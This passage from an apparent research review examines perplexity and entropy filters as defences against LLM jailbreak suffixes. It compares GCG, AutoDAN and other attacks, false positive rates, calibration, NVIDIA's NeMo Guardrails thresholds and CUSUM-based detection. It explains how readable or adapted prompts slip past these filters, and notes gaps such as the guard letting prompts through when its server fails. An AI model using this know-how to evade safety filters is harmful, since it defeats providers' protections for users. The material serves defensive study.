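These contrasts somewhat overstate the filter's effect. Without a perplexity filter, the GCG suffixes jailbroke GPT-3.5 in only 17% of attempts and GPT-4 in none, so the filter had few successful attacks to stop. Zou and colleagues reported far higher GCG rates, but they allowed several suffixes per request. Azure's prompt filter, which looks for harmful content, stopped about a fifth of the AutoDAN (Zhu) prompts, while the perplexity filter stopped none.

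The success rates are probably too high as well. Like Jain and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues judged success only by checking replies for stock refusal phrases. When they labelled 600 replies by hand to test this method, it gave a success rate of 73% on GPT-3.5 and 24% on GPT-4, compared with 57% and 11% from the human labels. If the same proportions hold for the filter test, the 66% would be about 50% and the 29% about 13%. Readable suffixes would still do far better than gibberish, but mainly on GPT-3.5. Both chatbots date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the attack would work on a current model.

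### Adapted prompts in the Purple Problem

Disputes about which replies count as harmful make results like these hard to compare. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, avoided this problem by defining a reply as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters never to use the word, and none used it on 285 held-out questions that invite it. GCG suffixes made the models use it again in nearly every reply.

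Putting a perplexity filter based on the method of Alon and Kamfonas in front of the models restored the defence completely. It stopped every GCG suffix on all three. Kim and colleagues then adapted their prompts to the filter, with these results:

| Model | Defence success, GCG suffixes | Defence success, adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 100% | 24.2% |

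Almost all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any of the natural questions. A whole-text average can be lowered without making the suffix readable, as happened in this test.

Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have caught these prompts. Their data support the claim about perplexity when the score is averaged over the whole prompt. But they didn't test a windowed score, and the gibberish tokens were still in the prompt, with the same low probabilities as before. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the kind of filter that Alon and Kamfonas proposed, but much weaker evidence against the windowed filter of Jain and colleagues.

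Adapting an attack can take little effort when the defender publishes the scoring rule. Kim and colleagues did it without a new search algorithm, though AutoDAN (Zhu) needed one. A finer-grained score might catch Kim and colleagues' adapted prompts, but AutoDAN's text is readable throughout, so it has no improbable stretch to find.

### An audit with hand-written prompts

The most recent test used no optimization. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. They call these semantic attacks, which work through the meaning of the text, for example by role-play, an invented persona or a hypothetical scenario. They sent the prompts to six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters from Google, DeepSeek, Microsoft, IBM, the Allen Institute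 and Alibaba. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption each defence depends on and predicted what would happen if that assumption failed. They predicted that the perplexity filter would detect almost none of the prompts at any threshold.

They recorded 3,000 results for the filter, from 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds. The filter never raised an alarm, and 346 of the results were successful jailbreaks.

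Those 346 successes include repeats, because each pairing of a prompt and a model appears once per threshold. On average, about 69 of the 600 pairings succeeded at each threshold. IBM's Granite 4.1 accounts for about 260 of the 346, and two models never complied. With no defence, the six models complied in 80 of the 600 pairings, all of them on Granite and Microsoft's Phi-4. The filter never raised an alarm, so it can't have caused the small drop from 80 to about 69, which probably reflects variation between runs. This account is hard to reconcile with 803 records that Pratap and colleagues list as filtered by a token-ratio heuristic without any score above the threshold.

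The absence of alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. Perplexity is a property of the prompt, so if one reference model scored them all, the 3,000 records contain only 100 separate texts. No alarms in 3,000 independent trials would put the detection rate below about 0.1%, but none in 100 only puts it below about 3%, which is still bad for a filter. Pratap and colleagues tested a token-ratio detector with a sliding window rather than the classifier on perplexity and length that Alon and Kamfonas recommend. They also didn't run ordinary prompts through their detector, so their claim that no threshold could catch these attacks without discarding most ordinary traffic goes beyond what they measured.

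The result also follows closely from the audit's definition of a semantic prompt, which had to be fluent, with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text. A filter that looks for unusually high perplexity will almost inevitably miss such prompts. Beyond this, the audit shows that these prompts still work on some models released long after the filters, and that an attacker can find them on public forums without knowing that a filter exists.

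### The reply that filters were never meant for this

Alon and Kamfonas had described the same gap when they proposed their filter. They reported that the 79 human-written jailbreaks they had were as low in perplexity as regular text, and listed the filter's failure on them among their findings. They also saw that fluent optimization might become a problem. They knew of a 2020 attack on programs that label parts of speech and parse sentences. The attack minimized GPT-2 perplexity to make its examples fluent, and they wrote that their proposal would not be relevant to this technique if it could match the perplexity of human text.

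Google DeepMind found the same limit when it tested a perplexity filter for Gemini, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of the user. The researchers expected the filter to work only on text that people can't read. It caught between 68% and 90% of the injections from Beam Search, an attack that produces gibberish, and flagged at most 1% of the harmless emails. It did poorly against Actor Critic, an automated attack that produces readable text.

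Pratap and colleagues accept this, and describe their result as a failure of deployment, not of design. A perplexity filter is the wrong tool to use as the only protection on a locally run model, but its record on gibberish is unchanged. The audit is therefore good evidence about the filters' scope, but it does not show that they fail at the task their designers set them.

That reply is less convincing for automated attacks that write readable text. The excuse for missing hand-written jailbreaks doesn't apply to AutoDAN (Zhu), BEAST and AdvPrompter, because they are programs too. The adaptive result of Jain and colleagues doesn't strengthen the reply either, because later the same year AutoDAN (Zhu) passed a perplexity filter and jailbroke Vicuna and Guanaco, two of the models they had used.

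Defenders of the filters can still point to Llama 2, which refuses more firmly. On that model, AutoDAN (Zhu) succeeded on only about 10% of new requests when its suffixes had a perplexity of around 200. When Zhu and colleagues gave the attack goal more weight, success rose to 35%, but average perplexity rose to 769. That is only a little below the cutoff of 884 in their other tests, and the spread was wide, so such a filter would probably block many of those suffixes. They say they sacrificed readability to jailbreak a heavily censored model. But they also credit the genetic attacks, including AutoDAN (Liu), with high success on Llama 2 using readable prompts, so the trade-off may come from their search method rather than the model.

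## How many ordinary prompts a filter blocks

Lowering a perplexity filter's cutoff catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary prompts. Defenders and critics of these filters disagree first about whether a company could accept a cutoff strict enough to be useful. Jain and colleagues found evidence for both sides, because the filters that stopped their GCG suffixes also blocked many harmless prompts.

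### A cutoff set on harmful requests

Jain and colleagues ran both their filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions that researchers use to compare chatbots. None of these prompts contained an attack, so every rejection was a false positive. The table shows the share of prompts that passed.

| Scoring model | Passed whole-prompt filter | Passed windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.9% | 85.2% |
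| Falcon-Instruct | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| ChatGLM | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Average | 93.7% | 91.1% |

On average, the whole-prompt filter blocked 6.3% of ordinary prompts and the windowed filter blocked 8.9%. The rates varied widely with the model used for scoring. With Guanaco, the windowed filter blocked nearly one ordinary prompt in six.

Much of this comes from the cutoff, which was the highest score of any of the 520 requests in AdvBench. Those requests are mostly single English sentences in one plain style, while ordinary instructions include lists, names, code and fragments, so many harmless prompts score above the cutoff. If ordinary prompts came from the same source as the AdvBench requests, each would have a 1 in 521 chance of scoring higher than all 520, and the filter would block about 0.2% of them. The whole-prompt filter blocked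 about thirty times that share.

The windowed filter rejects a prompt if any window scores too high, so a longer prompt has more chances to fail. If each 10-token window of ordinary text had a 0.5% chance of exceeding the cutoff, independently of the others, a 20-token request would fail 1% of the time and a 500-token document 22% of the time. Real windows aren't independent, since odd passages cluster, but long prompts will still fail more often. Windowing stops long requests from hiding a suffix, but it makes the filter more likely to block people who paste in long documents.

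For ChatGLM, by contrast, the windowed filter rejects fewer prompts than the unwindowed one. Each cutoff is a maximum, set by the single request or window in AdvBench with the highest perplexity, so it can be high or low partly by chance.

### Languages, code and short messages

A filter can have a low false positive rate overall and still block many ordinary prompts from one group of users. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* sets a limit on bigram perplexity that lets through 99.9% of natural text. The limit is 38,276, which is larger than Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a text exceeds it only if the bigram model predicts the text worse than uniform random guessing among those tokens would.

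The limit is less generous in some languages than in English. The paper also applies it to 300 requests from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, in English and in translation. The filter doesn't consider meaning, so the test shows how it treats each language. It rejected 0.3% of the requests in English, 29% in German, 68.7% in Finnish and none in Chinese.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is a large part of the reason. Tokenizers built mainly from English text give common English words a token each and break Finnish words into several fragments. A bigram model scores each fragment by how often it followed the previous one in the text used for counting. Finnish sequences are rare there, and the same fragments also occur in English, where other tokens usually follow them. Chinese probably avoids this problem because its characters have tokens that English doesn't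 use. Even in a mostly English collection, the token after a Chinese character is usually another Chinese character.

An average block rate can hide differences between languages. If 90% of a chatbot's prompts were in English and 10% in German, the filter would block about 3.2% of all prompts, and more than 90% of the blocked prompts would be in German.

Filters that use a neural language model have a milder form of the same weakness. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognize machine-written text, did worse on multilingual text with GPT-2 than with the larger GPT-Neo. The paper attributes this to GPT-2's mostly English training, which makes its estimates for other languages weaker and less stable. Alon and Kamfonas also used GPT-2 to score every prompt.

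Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and that a single cutoff and window size may not suit prompts on every topic.

Typing errors matter mostly in short prompts. The misspelled four-word sentence in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* has a GPT-2 perplexity of 1,045, just above the cutoff of 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas. Judging by the sentence's perplexity with and without the error, the error adds roughly 14 nats to its total negative log-likelihood. The same error in a 100-token message would raise the message's perplexity by only about 15%, but it would quadruple the perplexity of the 10-token window around it. A filter that scores each window separately would therefore be sensitive to typing errors even in long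 messages.

One-token messages have no perplexity score, because GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it. Alon and Kamfonas found 33 such messages in a set of conversations with GPT-4, including "yes", "continue" and "thanks". They point out that these replies make sense only after the earlier turns of the conversation. Scoring a message together with those turns would help, but their filter doesn't do this.

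### Choosing the prompts that set the cutoff

Most of these problems depend on which texts a defender uses to set the cutoff, a step called calibration. A defender can collect real prompts and set the cutoff to block a chosen share of them, instead of using the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests.

Turbal and colleagues set perplexity cutoffs using the opening messages of 5,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They put each model's cutoff at the 90th percentile of self-perplexity. The cutoffs differed by more than a factor of two across models, at 245 for Mistral-7B, 304 for Llama-3-70B, 378 for Llama-3-8B and 536 for Qwen2.5-7B.

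These cutoffs block one ordinary prompt in ten by design, yet they gave very little more protection than a looser cutoff would have. No GCG prompt got past them and succeeded, but GCG prompts usually have perplexities in the thousands or higher, which a looser cutoff would also catch. The cutoffs stopped none of the successful prompts from four attacks that produce readable text, on any of the four models.

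*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) uses stricter targets, with cutoffs that flag 1% or 5% of 735 real user prompts. One percent of 735 is about seven prompts, so the 1% cutoff depends on how unusual those few happen to be. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) picks the lowest cutoff that blocks none of its original samples. This is the maximum rule applied to the filter's own normal inputs instead of harmful requests, which suits an application whose inputs all look alike. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) calibrates on the fixed instructions that the developer places before each conversation, so it needs no outside prompts.

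| Work | Scoring model | How it sets the cutoff | Cutoff | Ordinary prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Model under attack | Highest score in AdvBench | Differs by model | 6.3% (whole prompt), 8.9% (windowed) |
| Turbal and colleagues | Model under attack | 90th percentile of real chats | 245 to 536 | 10% by design |
| Alon and Kamfonas | GPT-2 | Best F2 score on a mixed set | About 1,000 | Roughly 0.1% |
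| *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* | Bigram counts | Passes 99.9% of natural text | 38,276 | 0.1% by design |

The 0.1% figure for Alon and Kamfonas is an estimate based on their F2 score and the share of GCG prompts with perplexity above 1,000. Their ordinary prompts were also tidier than chatbot traffic. Two thirds came from one set of instructions for training models, and only 4% came from people talking to a chatbot. About 15,000 were reading-comprehension questions that began with one of two stock English instructions, and such fluent openings lower the average perplexity.

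Even a cutoff calibrated on real conversations may flag a different share of prompts on another service. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tests trained detectors of harmful prompts, not perplexity filters, but the calibration works the same way. The paper sets each detector's cutoff to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, another collection of chatbot conversations. The same cutoffs flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The collections differ in language, with 46% of the WildChat messages and 79% of the LMSYS messages in English. Also, 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained placeholders for removed personal details. These placeholders probably raise a prompt's perplexity, so the cutoffs of Turbal and colleagues may be somewhat too high for real messages.

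A perplexity filter can catch most plain GCG suffixes while blocking only about one ordinary prompt in a thousand, because the suffixes are so improbable. A stricter cutoff helps mainly against attackers who have partly lowered their suffixes' perplexity, and it causes many more false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to GCG, their cutoff stopped most of the attack's successes on Vicuna but flagged 10% of users' prompts.

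### A hundred attacks in a million prompts

How many false alarms a provider can accept depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, 100 of which carry a gibberish suffix, and the filter catches all 100. If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are attacks, $r$ the share of attacks caught and $f$ the false positive rate, then the share of flagged prompts that are attacks is

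$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.0001 and $r$ is 1, which gives the following results:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks among flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9% | about 89,000 | 1 in 890 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 2 |

The number of attacks is made up, and a popular target might see many more. But for half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the false positive rate (FPR) has to be as low as the share of attacks in the traffic. So a rate that looks small in a paper can be far too high in use. Google DeepMind calibrated its perplexity filter for Gemini 2.0 to a rate of 1% and called even that "such a high FPR".

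The F2 scores of Alon and Kamfonas also depend on the mix of prompts. Their cutoff of 400 scored 87.0% on suffix attacks in a test set where about 1.4% of the prompts were attacks. If only 100 prompts in a million were attacks, the same detection and false positive rates would give a score of about 5%. A provider that tuned the cutoff on its own traffic would choose a higher one. Alon and Kamfonas expected such differences, and wrote that the best balance depends partly on the harm of refusing legitimate requests. They also mention alarm fatigue, the tendency of people who see many false alarms to stop taking alarms seriously.

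False positives harm users more directly, because users get a refusal for no reason they can see. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), which tests filters that look for harmful content, argues that excessive false positives frustrate users and matter especially because most real use is benign.

### The thresholds in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is an NVIDIA software library for adding checks to a chatbot. Its documentation, *Jailbreak Protection*, describes two perplexity rules and their current default thresholds. Both rules use the large version of GPT-2.

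The rule aimed at optimized suffixes computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of a prompt, and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA set this threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts. The rule catches 49 of those 50, partly because they were used to set the threshold, and flags 0.04% of NVIDIA's ordinary prompts. A threshold chosen this way would catch about 96% of new GCG prompts of the same kind, on average. At these rates, if a million prompts contained 100 attacks, the rule would catch about 96 of them and raise about 400 false alarms.

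The rule examines only prompts of more than 20 words, which avoids most of the problems with short messages. But it counts words by spaces, so a Chinese prompt written without spaces counts as one word and the rule skips it.

The other rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags values above 89.79. It therefore flags long, predictable text, including many hand-written jailbreaks. A GCG prompt with a perplexity of 2,000 would need a length of about 180,000 to trigger it. The threshold is the average value for the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data, and *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a 2024 version of NVIDIA's guide, already listed it. The rule catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of ordinary prompts.

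NVIDIA checked the false positives by hand and found some jailbreaks mislabelled as ordinary prompts, so the actual false positive rate is probably lower. Many of the others resembled system prompts, the instructions a developer writes for a chatbot. NVIDIA considers the rule generally safe for applications that answer simple questions or look up documents, where users rarely send such text. Perplexity can help catch some readable jailbreaks when a filter flags unusually long and predictable text, but few services could tolerate this rule's false positive rate if they refused every flagged prompt.

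NVIDIA says both rules are for English only and will produce significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. The 0.04% therefore applies to an English-language service that handles little code, and a coding assistant would need its own measurement.

The documentation also advises developers to run the check on a separate server in production. The check took about two seconds per prompt on average on a CPU and about a tenth of a second on a GPU. If the server fails or takes too long to respond, the library lets the prompt through without notifying the user or the application, and NVIDIA recommends monitoring for this.

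Some gibberish filters use a trained model instead of perplexity. LLM Guard, another toolkit, has a gibberish scanner of this kind, which *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence* uses alongside its own perplexity filter. The scanner's developers have to choose training examples instead of a cutoff, which raises the same question of whether those examples resemble real prompts.

### Sending flagged prompts to a second check

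Defenders of the filters reply that a flagged prompt can go to another defence instead of being refused, as Jain and colleagues proposed. If the filter flags 8.9% of ordinary prompts, the second check would run on about 89,000 in a million, over 90% fewer than if it checked them all. If the second check wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary prompts, and its mistakes were unrelated to the filter's, about 890 of the million would be refused. That is about as many as a filter with a 0.1% false positive rate would refuse on its own.

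Those mistakes may well be related, though. A guard model, a separate model trained to recognize harmful prompts, could also misclassify the Finnish sentences or blocks of code that a perplexity filter wrongly blocks.

Paraphrasing, the other candidate, doesn't block any prompts but changes their wording. The windowed filter flagged 14.8% of ordinary prompts on Vicuna. If only those prompts are paraphrased, and the quality of their replies falls by the 10% that Jain and colleagues measured, the average loss is about 1.5%. The loss might be larger, since the flagged prompts include code and technical text, where exact wording matters. DeepMind's researchers expected paraphrasing to harm complicated or detailed prompts, although they saw no loss in their own test on email summaries. They also note that the main model can't start answering until the paraphrase is ready, while a classifier can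 run as the model answers.

Developers may use the filter to avoid a second check. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents its rules as a fast alternative to having a language model examine every prompt, and one that takes little compute. In its worked example, the chatbot refuses a GCG-style prompt without calling a language model.

A second check also examines only the prompts the filter flags, so a readable jailbreak with ordinary perplexity goes straight to the chatbot, even if a guard model would have caught it. Adding the check makes false positives less disruptive but doesn't reduce the number of attacks the filter misses.

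Jain and colleagues also suggest using flags to find malicious users, which would work well if false alarms fell on users at random. With a 0.1% false positive rate, someone who sends 100 ordinary prompts would have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of three or more flags, while a person testing GCG suffixes would soon have dozens. But each person tends to write in the same language and about the same subjects, so false alarms concentrate on particular users. The bigram filter would flag about two in three prompts from a person who wrote only in Finnish, making their account look much like an attacker's.

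## Detectors that look for a change within the prompt

When a readable suffix has the same perplexity as an ordinary question, no cutoff on whole-prompt perplexity can separate them. Defenders of statistical filters answer that perplexity is an average, so it ignores where the improbable tokens are. In a prompt with an optimized suffix, a person wrote the request and a search program wrote the rest. If the two parts differ measurably, the statistics should change partway through the prompt even when the average looks normal. Critics expect a good fluency objective to remove that difference too, and this is the second point on which the two sides disagree.

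### Labelling each token

The windowed filter of Jain and colleagues scores a prompt in fixed-length chunks, while token-level detection labels each token as ordinary or adversarial. In *Token-level adversarial prompt detection based on perplexity measures and contextual information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) base each label on the probability that a language model gives the token and on the neighboring tokens.

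The neighbours matter because one token's probability is a poor guide. Ordinary sentences contain a surprising token now and then, such as a person's name, and gibberish contains some tokens that follow naturally from the one before. A simple scheme of this kind puts a cost on every possible labelling and picks the cheapest. Suppose that calling a token ordinary costs its negative log-probability in nats, calling it adversarial costs a flat 6, and every change of label between neighbours costs 5. For a prompt whose last four tokens are a suffix, the result is:

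| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Label without neighbours | ord. | adv. | ord. | ord. | adv. | ord. | adv. | adv. |
| Label with neighbours | ord. | ord. | ord. | ord. | adv. | adv. | adv. | adv. |

Labelling token 2 adversarial would lower the objective by 3 nats, but the two extra label changes would raise it by 10. Labelling token 6 ordinary would lower it by 4 and raise it by 10 for the same reason. The labelling that minimizes the objective therefore changes once, where the suffix begins.

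Hu and colleagues display their labels as a heatmap over the text, so a reviewer can see which words caused an alarm. But the method still relies on improbable tokens. If every token in a readable suffix has a surprisal of 2 or 3 nats, the ordinary label always fits better and the method detects nothing.

### Training a classifier on known suffixes

A trained classifier could detect features of a suffix other than its improbability. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, took their idea from AmpleGCG, a language model that other researchers had trained to write working suffixes. They reasoned that if one model can learn to write suffixes, the suffixes must follow a pattern that another can learn to recognize.

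The filter first uses a segmentation model to split a prompt into pieces of about a sentence each. A version of BERT then labels each piece as ordinary or adversarial. If an adversarial piece has ordinary pieces on both sides, the filter relabels it as ordinary, since an adversarial suffix rarely sits in the middle of ordinary text. The filter deletes the remaining adversarial pieces and sends the rest to the chatbot, which ideally receives the harmful request without the suffix and refuses it.

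The classifier's training data included 419,429 different suffixes from GCG and two versions of AmpleGCG, each attached to an ordinary instruction. In the test, each harmful request came with 20 suffixes and counted as a success for the attacker if any of them worked.

| Target | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AmpleGCG-plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
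| GPT-3.5, AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, AmpleGCG-plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The abstract claims a reduction to below 4%, but this doesn't hold for GPT-3.5. In one failure on that model, the filter removed the gibberish but left two ordinary words from the start of the suffix, which were enough to make the model comply.

The filter also reduced the success of attacks that repeat parts of the prompt to lower its average perplexity, which Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt score handles badly. On 50 requests to GPT-3.5, success fell from about 80% to between 16% and 18%. However, the filter can also delete part of an ordinary user's harmless message without telling them. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, fell by 3.9% on Mistral-7B and 5.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, while accuracy on most of the other tasks changed by less than 2%.

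All these results are for gibberish suffixes. The test suffixes came from the same family of generators as the training data, and none came from an attack with a fluency objective. Khachaturov and Mullins warn that the filter may miss attacks without a discernible suffix.

### Entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues, whose detector appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, built it specifically for readable suffixes. It measures next-token entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about the next token before it sees it:

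$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If four tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, the entropy is $\log 4$, or about 1.39 nats. If one token is nearly certain, the entropy is close to zero.

Entropy and negative log-probability can differ greatly at the same position. After "in front", the model assigns nearly all of the probability to "of", so the entropy is low. If the next token is "banana", its negative log-probability is very high, but the entropy stays low because it doesn't depend on which token appears.

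A readable suffix might raise the entropy even when all its tokens are fairly probable. Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that high entropy gives an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from, and AutoDAN (Zhu) does most of its steering at high-entropy positions. They observed that ordinary and harmful requests both have entropies similar to the system prompt's, while optimized suffixes often shift the entropy for many tokens in a row.

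### A baseline from the system prompt

To decide what level of entropy is normal, Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the tokens of the system prompt. They take the median as the typical value $\hat\mu_0$, and measure the spread by the median absolute deviation:

$$\hat\sigma_0 = 1.4826 \cdot \text{median}\,\lvert H_i^{\text{sys}} - \hat\mu_0 \rvert$$

The constant makes this equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. Medians are useful because a few odd tokens in the system prompt hardly affect them. Suppose five tokens have entropies of 1.2, 2.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 6.0. The median is 2.2, and the distances from it are 1.0, 0.2, 0, 0.4 and 3.8. The median of those distances is 0.4, so the spread is about 0.59. The ordinary standard deviation would be about 1.9, more than three times as large, because of the single 6.0.

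Each token in the user's message then gets a standardized score,

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

With these values, a token with an entropy of 2.67 nats has a score of about 0.8. A single score of that size doesn't indicate a change, since ordinary text often varies by more.

### Adding up small shifts

To find a shift that is small but lasting, the detector keeps a running sum, known as CUSUM, that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

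$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a level $h$. At every step it subtracts a slack $k$, so that shifts smaller than $k$ don't build up. The main experiments use $k = 0$.

Take $h = 4$ and a message of 12 tokens in which the suffix starts at token 8:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
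| $Z_t$ | 2.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $W_t$ | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The two spikes raise the sum to 2.5 and 3.0, but the tokens after them bring it back to zero. No token in the suffix scores above 0.8, yet the sum reaches 4 after five of them. The detector estimates that the suffix began at the token after the sum's last zero before the alarm. That zero is at token 7, so the estimate is token 8, which is correct here.

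A single-token filter would score the spike at token 4 far above anything in the suffix. A five-token window would do better, averaging 0.8 on the suffix and at most 0.36 on any window before it. If the shift were only 0.4, the window could barely distinguish the suffix from the text before it, but the running sum would still reach 4 after ten tokens. $W_t$ equals the largest total of $Z - k$ over any stretch that ends at token $t$, or zero if every total is negative. It therefore covers windows of every length at once, and sums the scores instead of averaging them.

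Summing the scores also accumulates small differences between a user's writing and the system prompt. If ordinary text scored 0.1 per token on average, the sum would reach 4 after about 40 tokens. A higher slack protects against this but slows detection. With $k = 0.5$, the detector would need 14 tokens of the suffix in the table to raise an alarm.

### A benchmark matched on perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector with 1,012 attacks and 1,012 ordinary prompts on each of six open models. Each attack is a harmful request with an optimized suffix. GCG produced 200 of the suffixes, AutoDAN (Zhu) 200, AdvPrompter 312, BEAST 100 and a version of AutoDAN (Liu) 200. Half the ordinary prompts come from TyDiQA, a multilingual set of questions, and half from OpenOrca, a set of instructions.

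The benchmark's ordinary prompts were chosen to have the same distribution of perplexities as the AutoDAN (Zhu), AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts, so the perplexity of the whole prompt can't separate attacks from ordinary prompts. Its AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random ordinary prompt, was between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models, where 0.5 is chance. These results don't show how well perplexity filters work in general, because the benchmark only tests whether other signals can detect attacks when whole-prompt perplexity can't.

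The table compares the running sum with windowed perplexity at five window lengths, using F1, which weighs precision and recall equally. The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, in which thresholds were chosen on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth.

| Model | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 15 tokens | 20 tokens | Running sum of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
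| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

A filter that flagged every prompt would score 0.67 on this benchmark, because half the prompts are attacks. A 20-token window scores barely higher on some models, probably because it averages the suffix with the surrounding text. No length is best on every model, and on most models the lengths from 1 to 15 are too close to rank. On Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the best window is a single token, so the least probable token in a prompt helps identify attacks on its own.

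The running sum has the highest F1 on all six models, though its lead over the best window on Vicuna-7B is only 0.001. On four of the six, the lead is smaller than the standard deviation of the running sum's F1 across the five test splits. On LLaMA-2-7B, the running sum's AUROC was 0.88, against 0.77 for the best window, but on Vicuna-7B the single-token window was ahead, at 0.85 against 0.82.

The windows in this comparison don't overlap. A sliding window is stricter. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) found that a sliding 10-token window, set to flag 0.5% of ordinary prompts, cut the success rate of suffix attacks to near zero on almost all of 13 models. But an attack that only replaces words in the request with synonyms kept at least three quarters of its successes on every model.

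### Accumulation matters more than entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also separated the two new ingredients of their detector, the entropy and the running sum, on LLaMA-2-7B:

| Method | F1 with token loss | F1 with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Highest single token | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Perplexity filters already use token loss, the negative log-probability of each token. Switching to the running sum improved F1 by 12 to 14 points with either token loss or entropy, while switching from token loss to entropy lowered it. Readable suffixes therefore do leave a trace in token loss, at least on this model, and the running sum recovers it.

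They write that they kept entropy because, unlike token loss, it can use the system prompt as a baseline. It isn't obvious why token loss can't, since a model also gives a probability to every token of the system prompt.

Prompt length might explain part of the gain. The benchmark matches attack and ordinary prompts on perplexity but not on length, and a running maximum tends to grow as a prompt gets longer. An attack prompt contains a request and a suffix, while half the ordinary prompts are single questions. Alon and Kamfonas found that length helped greatly in separating attacks from ordinary prompts, and none of the baselines here uses length.

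One of the side experiments supports this. With a slack of −0.5, the sum grows by about half a unit on every token of typical text, so it partly reflects the number of tokens. F1 rose on all six models, to between 0.81 and 0.86. A slack of 0.5, which suppresses slow growth, lowered F1 on every model, and the detector scored below the best window on both Vicuna models.

But length can't be the whole explanation. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues lined up the attack prompts by the point where the suffix starts, the typical sum rose after that point, quickly for GCG and more gradually for AutoDAN and AdvPrompter. A comparison on prompts of equal length would show how much of the gain comes from the suffix itself.

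### Where the alarms fall

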